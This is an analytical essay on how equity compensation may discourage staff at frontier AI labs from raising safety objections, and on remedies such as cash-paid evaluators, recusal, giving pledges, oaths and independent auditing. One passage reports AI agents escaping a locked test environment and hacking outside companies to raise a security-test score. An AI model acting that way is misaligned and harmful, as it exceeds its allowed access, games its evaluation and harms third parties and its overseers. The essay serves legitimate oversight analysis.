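Employees who stay and object can also lose their jobs, though the cause is often disputed. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce pornographic content. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and denied that her objections had played any part. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". The case is relevant to safety only if her objections contributed to the firing.

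Mills notes that earlier safety resignations came after years of work, when the researchers' stock had presumably vested. This timing does not show that they waited for the money. When shares vest every month after an initial waiting period, anyone who leaves after that period keeps some shares and forfeits others, whatever their reasons.

### When the principled choice also paid

Anthropic's seven co-founders gave up good positions at OpenAI, a leading lab, for a start-up that might have failed. By September 2026 each held about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

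Nobody in 2021 could have counted on such a sum, so it does not show that they left out of greed. But founding a technology company is a common way to seek a fortune, and founders get a much larger share of the company than employees do. Their departure is good evidence that they disagreed with OpenAI, but weak evidence that they would give up money for safety, since leaving gave them a chance of becoming far richer.

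The same problem applies to people who stayed. Some researchers at other labs reportedly turned down very large pay offers from Meta in 2025. Suppose one of them worked at Anthropic and held shares worth $10 million at that year's staff sale. Anthropic's value has since risen about twentyfold, so those shares would have been worth around $200 million when the company listed. Turning down $100 million from Meta to keep them would have been profitable. The researcher could not have known this, but someone who expected Anthropic to do well would have needed little principle to stay. A refusal by someone with no shares would be much stronger evidence of principle.

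#### Promises to give the money away

The co-founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg reports that Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity. He no longer owns these shares but still votes them. They were worth about $380 million at the offer price but made up only 2% of the shares listed under his name.

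A person who expects to give away most of a fortune has less reason to risk other people's lives for it. But a founder who gave away 90% of $20 billion would still have $2 billion that rose and fell with the share price.

Large donations can spread the conflict of interest to people who do not work for a lab. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, runs on a $36 million grant. Its funder, Coefficient Giving, is waiting for much more money to arrive once Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The organisations that check the labs may therefore have a financial reason to want the labs to do well. They may still be strict, and without the money there might be far fewer people checking the labs.

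### Letters signed together

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and asked for protections for staff who warn about risks, including a way to do so anonymously. Signers who still worked at the labs risked annoying the people who decided their pay and promotion, and some who had left may have worried about shares they could not yet sell. California's SB 53 later gave some staff who work on risk part of what the letter had asked for.

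Staff opposed their employers more directly in the Pentagon dispute. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen their limits on AI. More than 600 Google employees later signed a separate letter against their company's deal, according to Fortune (2026), and some DeepMind staff turned to a union. Both companies signed with the Pentagon anyway. Competition makes such requests especially hard to grant, because a competitor could take the business that the employer turns down.

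#### Pacing the Frontier

A much friendlier request, "Pacing the Frontier", drew slightly more signatures. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published it to ask the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The number of signatories passed 1,200 the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and later passed 1,300.

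A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, much like the one in the race model. The letter proposed to solve this by slowing everyone at once.

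Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who signed the letter were agreeing with their company's leadership. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Amodei signed, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Signers would not have to give up anything unless the government acted, and their competitors would then have to slow down too.

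The letter is therefore better evidence of what staff believe than of what they would give up. More than a thousand people with a financial interest in rapid progress said publicly that the world might need to slow it down, so their shares had not stopped them from recognizing the danger. But the letter is an incomplete measure of what staff believe. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ more than 9,000 people, so the signers would be at most about 14% of their staff even if they all worked at those two companies. Some of the people who didn't sign may have disagreed, while others may never have seen the letter or may have thought it too weak.

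#### The November 2023 letter

When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and threatening to leave with him. This was the largest staff revolt at a frontier lab, and it openly opposed the employer, since the board was in charge of the company. Altman returned within days.

A sale of staff shares was pending at the time, and employees could expect to lose it if the company fell apart, so a purely selfish employee would have signed. An employee who was loyal to Altman would also have signed, as would one who believed that the board had made a terrible mistake and that OpenAI would do more good under Altman. Some probably signed because everyone around them had.

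If staff with more shares to sell were more likely to sign, that could reflect either greed or loyalty, because long-serving staff had more shares and had also known Altman longer. It would be more informative to know how people without vested equity behaved, especially those who had never worked closely with him.

At least one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, says he refused to sign, according to the summary of his account in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. He had also written a memo about what he considered terrible cybersecurity, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the company reprimanded him for this and later fired him for leaking a document that contained nothing confidential. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, he lost his job after twice going against his colleagues or managers, though his refusal to sign may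 have played no part in the firing.

The signers also gave up nothing in the end, because they never had to carry out the threat. It showed how much power a lab's staff have when they act together, since a company that could replace almost any one of its employees still cannot replace most of them at once. Staff could also threaten to leave in order to delay a dangerous launch, but the delay might lower the value of their shares.

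### What exceptions can prove

The more serious worry about equity is that staff are less likely to object when objecting would cost them a lot of money. A few brave individuals like Kokotajlo and Coxon cannot refute that. They do refute the claim that people always choose the money, since one person who knowingly gives up a large sum on principle is enough to disprove it, but hardly anyone who worries about equity believes that claim.

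Two hypothetical labs each have 200 employees with the same serious doubt about a model. The first lab pays in cash, and 80 of them object openly. The second pays in shares that have not vested, and only 20 object. Being paid in equity has kept 60 people at the second lab quiet, three quarters of those who would otherwise have spoken. Yet 20 objectors are more than enough to attract wide press coverage and persuade readers that money does not influence the lab's staff.

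The number of resignations has to be compared with the number of colleagues who had the same doubts and stayed. If five people resign over a danger that ten people knew about, half of those who knew were willing to leave, but if 500 knew, only 1% were. The news would look much the same in both cases, because reporters can count the people who resigned but not those who stayed silent.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is well above OpenAI's ordinary turnover, which was about a third of new hires over two years. But the estimate doesn't show how many left in protest. William Saunders, who had worked on the same safety team as Leike, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why. Some of the others may have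 wanted a change or followed friends to another lab.

#### Refusals make news and silence does not

Outsiders also hear about a biased sample, because people who resign on principle often want publicity and people who keep quiet to protect a fortune have every reason not to mention it. Suppose the press learns of 10 of the 20 objectors at the second lab, but only two of the 180 people who kept quiet ever admit it.

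| Hypothetical lab | Objected | Kept quiet | Share who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 people with doubts | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Those the public hears about | 10 | 2 | 83% |

A reader who trusted the reported cases would think that most people with doubts speak up, when only one in ten does.

The public record can also understate how many people object. The most effective objections may never become public, because a manager listens, the team fixes the flaw and nobody has a reason to resign. If 60 of the 180 apparently silent people had objected in private, the true share of objectors would be 40%, not 10%. Researchers who turn down a job at a lab on principle seldom announce it either. The public record is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common restraint is.

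#### Refusing may be cheaper for the rich

A wealthy early employee who resigns and forfeits $2 million shows far less willingness to sacrifice than Kokotajlo did, because the same loss hurts a richer person less. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth feels equally bad for rich and poor people. On that assumption, losing $2 million would have hurt Kokotajlo's family nearly 50 times as much as it would hurt someone with $52 million.

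Wealth makes some kinds of objection easier to afford, but not all. An employee who resigns gives up a fixed amount of unvested equity, which matters less to someone who is already rich. But a public warning that lowers the share price by 10% costs anyone whose wealth is all in the company's shares 10% of that wealth, however rich they are.

Senior staff who leave can lose more than money. Turner thought that Dean could easily afford to leave and that every technology company would want to hire him. He also recognised that Dean would be giving up a prestigious job that seemed made for him, at a company where he had spent a quarter of his life and colleagues revered him. Even someone who does not need the salary may find those things hard to give up.

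## What staff and employers can do about the pressure

Employers can reduce what employees lose if they object to a launch, and can give the launch decision to someone who would lose nothing by objecting. Employees can limit their financial stake in the company, or decide what they would refuse to do before they have much to lose by refusing. The best evidence on whether such measures work comes from experiments and from other industries.

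### Changing what evaluators own

In *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, Scholl proposes paying the people who judge a model's safety in cash instead of shares of equal value. An evaluator without shares has less reason to hide a bad result or convince herself that it isn't bad. She could still lose her job, so cash removes only part of the pressure.

Commenters first raised the cost of replacing equity with cash. One estimated that mid-level technical staff at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take an extra $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. OpenAI's stock grants averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so replacing the stock of 100 evaluators with cash would cost $150 million a year, or 2.5% of the value of the stock granted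 to all its staff. A lab without that much cash could sell the shares it would have granted the evaluators to investors and pay the evaluators from the proceeds.

The gains evaluators would give up are a bigger problem. Someone who took $1 million in cash instead of shares at the price of Anthropic's 2025 staff sale would have missed a gain of about $19 million. Researchers who expect that kind of growth will avoid the job. An employer can offer more cash or put the money in a broad stock market fund, but it can't match a twentyfold rise without giving the evaluator the stake it wants to remove.

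The company also has to decide who counts as an evaluator. Safety staff are obvious candidates, but so are the leaders who act on their findings, and those leaders hold the most shares. Whoever the company chooses, other staff will still contribute to the judgement, and a researcher who wants to become an evaluator will have to give up equity. One commenter would have felt much more comfortable if no technical or policy staff held profit-sharing equity, but recognised that this might cost too much.

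Paying evaluators in cash rather than equity would also make them somewhat less credible, because they would no longer share their colleagues' losses. But an evaluator who feels part of the group may soften bad news before delivering it, and when the evidence is ambiguous, nobody else can tell.

Another objection was that someone who has already been paid has no financial stake in how AI turns out. A commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the lab or the world produced AI that safely made life massively better. Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and the evaluator might wait decades. Another suggestion was to pay evaluators only if events proved them right, with a huge prize. This would exclude people without other income. It would also fail to reward the most useful evaluators, since someone who stops a dangerous model can seldom prove what it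 would have done.

None of these schemes deals with shares that evaluators already own. A lab could let or require evaluators to sell all their shares when they take the job. Once a company is listed, US rules allow employees to sell on a schedule they set earlier, when they had no inside information. Those sales can continue even if an evaluator later learns of a danger that would otherwise bar them from selling. A trustee can also sell the shares, but putting them in a trust achieves little until they are sold, because the evaluator knows what the trust holds and still gains when the price rises.

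#### Keeping large shareholders out of launch decisions

A recusal rule bars people from decisions in which they have a personal interest. A lab could bar anyone with more than $1 million in its shares from voting on a release without changing anybody's pay. But by outside estimates, the median Anthropic employee holds about $10 million in shares and each co-founder about $20 billion, so the rule would exclude the co-founders and most of the people who understand the model.

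The lab could instead give a few people without shares the power to stop a launch, and have the experts brief them. The people with this power would depend on evidence that shareholders had selected and summarised, so they would need direct access to test results and the right to order more tests. Naming one person may also be better than naming a large committee, because people in the charity-voting experiment behaved worse when the rules required more of them to agree.

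### Promises to give the money away

Jay Bailey was considering joining a frontier company's safety team and suspected that the money would affect the decision, as it probably affects others who think they are immune. As a precaution, Bailey promised to donate everything such a job would pay above a less lucrative alternative, and told several close friends or relatives. Almost at once, the frontier job Bailey was applying for became much less appealing, before any offer had arrived. Bailey had not noticed the pull of the money until then, and could detect it only by comparing how the job felt before and after the promise.

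This is one person's introspection, with no comparison group, but it suggests an easy test that any applicant can try. Bailey has also invited people to ask about the promise in conversation, even in front of others, which makes the promise harder to drop quietly.

The promise reduces the cost of leaving as well as the attraction of joining. The engineer in the earlier vesting example would forfeit $7.2 million if she resigned at month 24 after the share price had tripled. If she had promised to donate all of it, resigning would not make her any poorer, but her charities would lose the money. If she cares about them, she still has a reason to stay, which could cloud her judgement. She could remove that reason by promising the money to a cause she doesn't care about, but then it would do much less good.

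A promise like this also needs a definition of the surplus that won't change with its maker's feelings. An engineer could write down today that her alternative job would pay $200,000 a year, and that she will give everything she earns above that to charity, including any rise in the value of her shares.

Staff who want to keep their high pay can still avoid depending on it by keeping their living costs low. Someone with $500,000 in savings can live for five years without pay if she spends $100,000 a year, but for only 15 months if she spends $400,000. Low living costs reduce the fear of losing a salary, but do much less to reduce the desire to keep a fortune. Friends outside the company also help, since staff can then leave without losing their social lives.

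### Does deciding in advance protect judgement?

An employee can also write down, before she has much at stake, what would make her object or resign. In *When would you leave Anthropic?*, Lovkush describes suggesting this to an Anthropic researcher at a party. The researcher expected that people would copy a standard statement and that it would have no consequences. Lovkush then suggested that staff post every six months that they had reflected on the risks and benefits and had decided to stay or leave. People could copy that too, but he thought most would not claim to have reflected if they hadn't. The two ended up discussing the idea of a private conversation every six months with someone who would help the researcher explore their own views.

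*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) provides the closest experimental evidence. Participants advised a client on two products. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B had either an 80% or a 40% chance, and each was equally likely. Before giving advice, the adviser saw the result of one random draw from B and learned which product would earn her a 15-cent commission.

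Suppose the draw from B paid nothing. That result is three times as likely if B is the bad version as if it is the good one, so the chance that B is bad rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that B pays $2 is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 50%, so B is worth $1.00 to the client on average, compared with $1.20 for A. An adviser who recommends B for the commission gains 15 cents, and a client who follows her advice loses 20 cents on average.

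When the evidence and the commission favored different products, 79% of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them. Among those who saw the evidence first, 62% did, which is still a majority. The comparison covers 213 people and agrees with the older lawsuit and commission experiments, in which an honest first reading also limited later bias.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let other advisers choose whether to see the evidence or their commission first. When the choice was free, 45% of a general sample and 55% of people working in finance and law chose the evidence first. When it cost money, 30% would pay to see the evidence first and 41% to see the commission first. Less selfish advisers were more likely to want the evidence first, so a voluntary evidence-first scheme at a lab would tend to attract the people who need it least.

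The researchers gave advisers the order they chose only three times in four, which made it possible to separate the effect of the order from the character of the person choosing it. Among advisers who got their choice, those who had asked to see the commission first gave self-serving advice about 20 percentage points more often. This gap disappeared among those who got the opposite order. Employers therefore have good reason to show everyone the commission later. Shrinking the commission to one cent cut the share who would pay to see it first to 13%, but doubling it to 30 cents did not produce a similar rise. This is consistent with the suspicion that removing a stake does more than reducing it.

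An evaluator who owns shares in her lab knows she has a stake in the results, but the lab can require her to write down what would count as a failure before she sees them. It can also ask outside reviewers to judge test data without telling them whose model produced it. Anthropic's trouble with vague thresholds shows how hard it is to define failure in advance, so evaluators will sometimes need to revise their definition. If they have to record the old definition and their reason for changing it, colleagues can at least see when a change helped the model pass.

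#### Oaths and pledges

Some professions ask people to swear to behave well. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) mentions the MBA Oath and the Dutch Banker's Oath, and notes that earlier studies of oaths had mixed results. In a much larger test, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game for real money. Some first took one of 21 oaths, and others took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best.

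Swearing an oath takes almost no effort, so even a gain of five points would be worthwhile. But these players swore just before they filed their returns, with small sums at stake, whereas a lab employee may have to keep her promise for years while her shares multiply in value.

Turner thinks the Google DeepMind signers of the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons mostly failed to uphold it. They had stated what they would not support, but not what they would do if their employer went ahead. Hassabis has said that the company's principles have not changed, but Turner points out in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the weapons prohibition. Turner thinks a signer in that position should explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit.

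A more useful promise would name an event, an action and a deadline. For example, an evaluator might put in writing that if the company launches a model after a failed test without adding the promised safeguard, she will write to the board within a week, and resign if the board has not acted within a month. She could give copies to two friends outside the company. She might still break the promise, but she would find it harder to convince herself that she had kept it.

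### Evaluators with a different paymaster

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years they assigned each of these factories an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more.

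Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories cut theirs the most.

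*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same team's report for one of the study's funders, describes how competition had affected the old market. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, but a thorough one cost 20,000 to 40,000 to carry out. Audits of textile plants, which dominated the sample, were at the top of that range. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not do accurate work at a profit. The new system paid auditors an average of 45,000 rupees per audit. In a separate part of the experiment, increasing government inspections from two to four a year had no significant effect on pollution.

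The Gujarat experiment is the strongest field evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers assigned factories at random and checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements. But they introduced four changes together: assigning auditors to factories, paying them from a central pool, repeating some visits and offering a bonus for accuracy. We therefore can't tell how much each contributed. A lab that paid an outside evaluator from a neutral fund but chose the evaluator itself might get little of the benefit. The Gujarat auditors also measured known pollutants against a legal limit, and the regulator could close a factory. AI evaluators agree less on what to measure, but repeating a random fifth of their tests would still catch much careless or dishonest work.

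#### What happened at Boeing

American aviation shows what can go wrong when the evaluators stay on the company's payroll. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf, and such company units routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work on large aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, in *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), reported at least three instances in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests. One had agreed to play down the novelty of the flight-control software later involved in both crashes, because Boeing feared that regulators would otherwise demand more certification work and pilot training. The investigators found no evidence that this employee had told the FAA about the plan. They also described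 tremendous financial pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus model.

Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA now gives each of these Boeing employees an adviser to contact at the agency. Boeing has also put many of them under supervisors with regulatory experience. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported that 40.1% of respondents to a 2019 survey had experienced interference with their work, compared with 13.9% in 2022. The share worried about retaliation fell from 37.1% to 24.1%.

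That looks like real progress, even though the same company still paid the staff. However, Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, whereas an outside firm ran the later one with new questions. In between, the FAA ran its own survey, in which 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. An FAA manager wrote that year that Boeing's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). In the 2022 figures, about one in four still feared retaliation for doing the job properly.

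Moving evaluators onto a public payroll would not be enough either, because they would still need managers who act on their findings. The House investigators found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing.

### What one lab can do alone

A lab can remove every condition on criticism from its exit agreements without spending anything, and still protect its trade secrets. It can also promise in writing that critics may sell their shares on the same terms as everyone else. The lab loses only its power to discourage embarrassing remarks. These changes help former employees more than current ones, who can still lose a promotion or their unvested shares, even where whistleblower law covers some of their reports.

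Clear norms are also easy to write down. Some industries let any worker stop a job that looks unsafe, and a lab could give its evaluators the same authority over a launch. False alarms would delay launches, perhaps by a few days each if senior staff reviewed them quickly. There is evidence that a clear norm can weaken the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway, so the lab should state which acts nobody may perform, whatever rivals do. It must also apply the rule to its most valuable researchers, because the Amsterdam traders kept breaking a norm that they could see others break.

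A company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic can afford to pay a hundred evaluators in cash instead of shares. It probably can't afford to do this for all its staff, since a rival could keep offering shares and hire away anyone who expected them to rise. Independent assignment of evaluators also works badly if only one lab adopts it. If that lab accepts a strict evaluator while its rivals shop for lenient ones, the strict evaluator has one client and the lenient ones have the rest, much as with pollution auditors in Gujarat. A rule could require all frontier labs to pay into a common fund and let someone else choose their evaluators. Long pauses also need a rule that covers every frontier lab, which is why the labs have asked for legislation.

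Employees could try to create a common rule themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop work on more capable models for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every frontier lab sign it. A website would show how many had signed at each lab, without naming the labs, and would keep signers' names secret until enough people had signed. Nobody would have to stop alone, which addresses the excuse that anyone who stops would just be replaced. Signers could also keep their jobs if their employers tolerated the stoppage, whereas people who resign lose their bargaining power along with their unvested options, as a commenter in *What if AI safety employees unionised* noted.

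The organiser would have to confirm where each signer worked without alerting the employer, and the proposal has no real solution to this. It also names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the labs that should take part, although researchers in China could face consequences worse than dismissal. If the Chinese labs stayed out, American signers could again say that someone else would continue the work. Some signers could not afford months without pay, and a researcher on an H-1B work visa who lost her job would have 60 days to find another sponsor.
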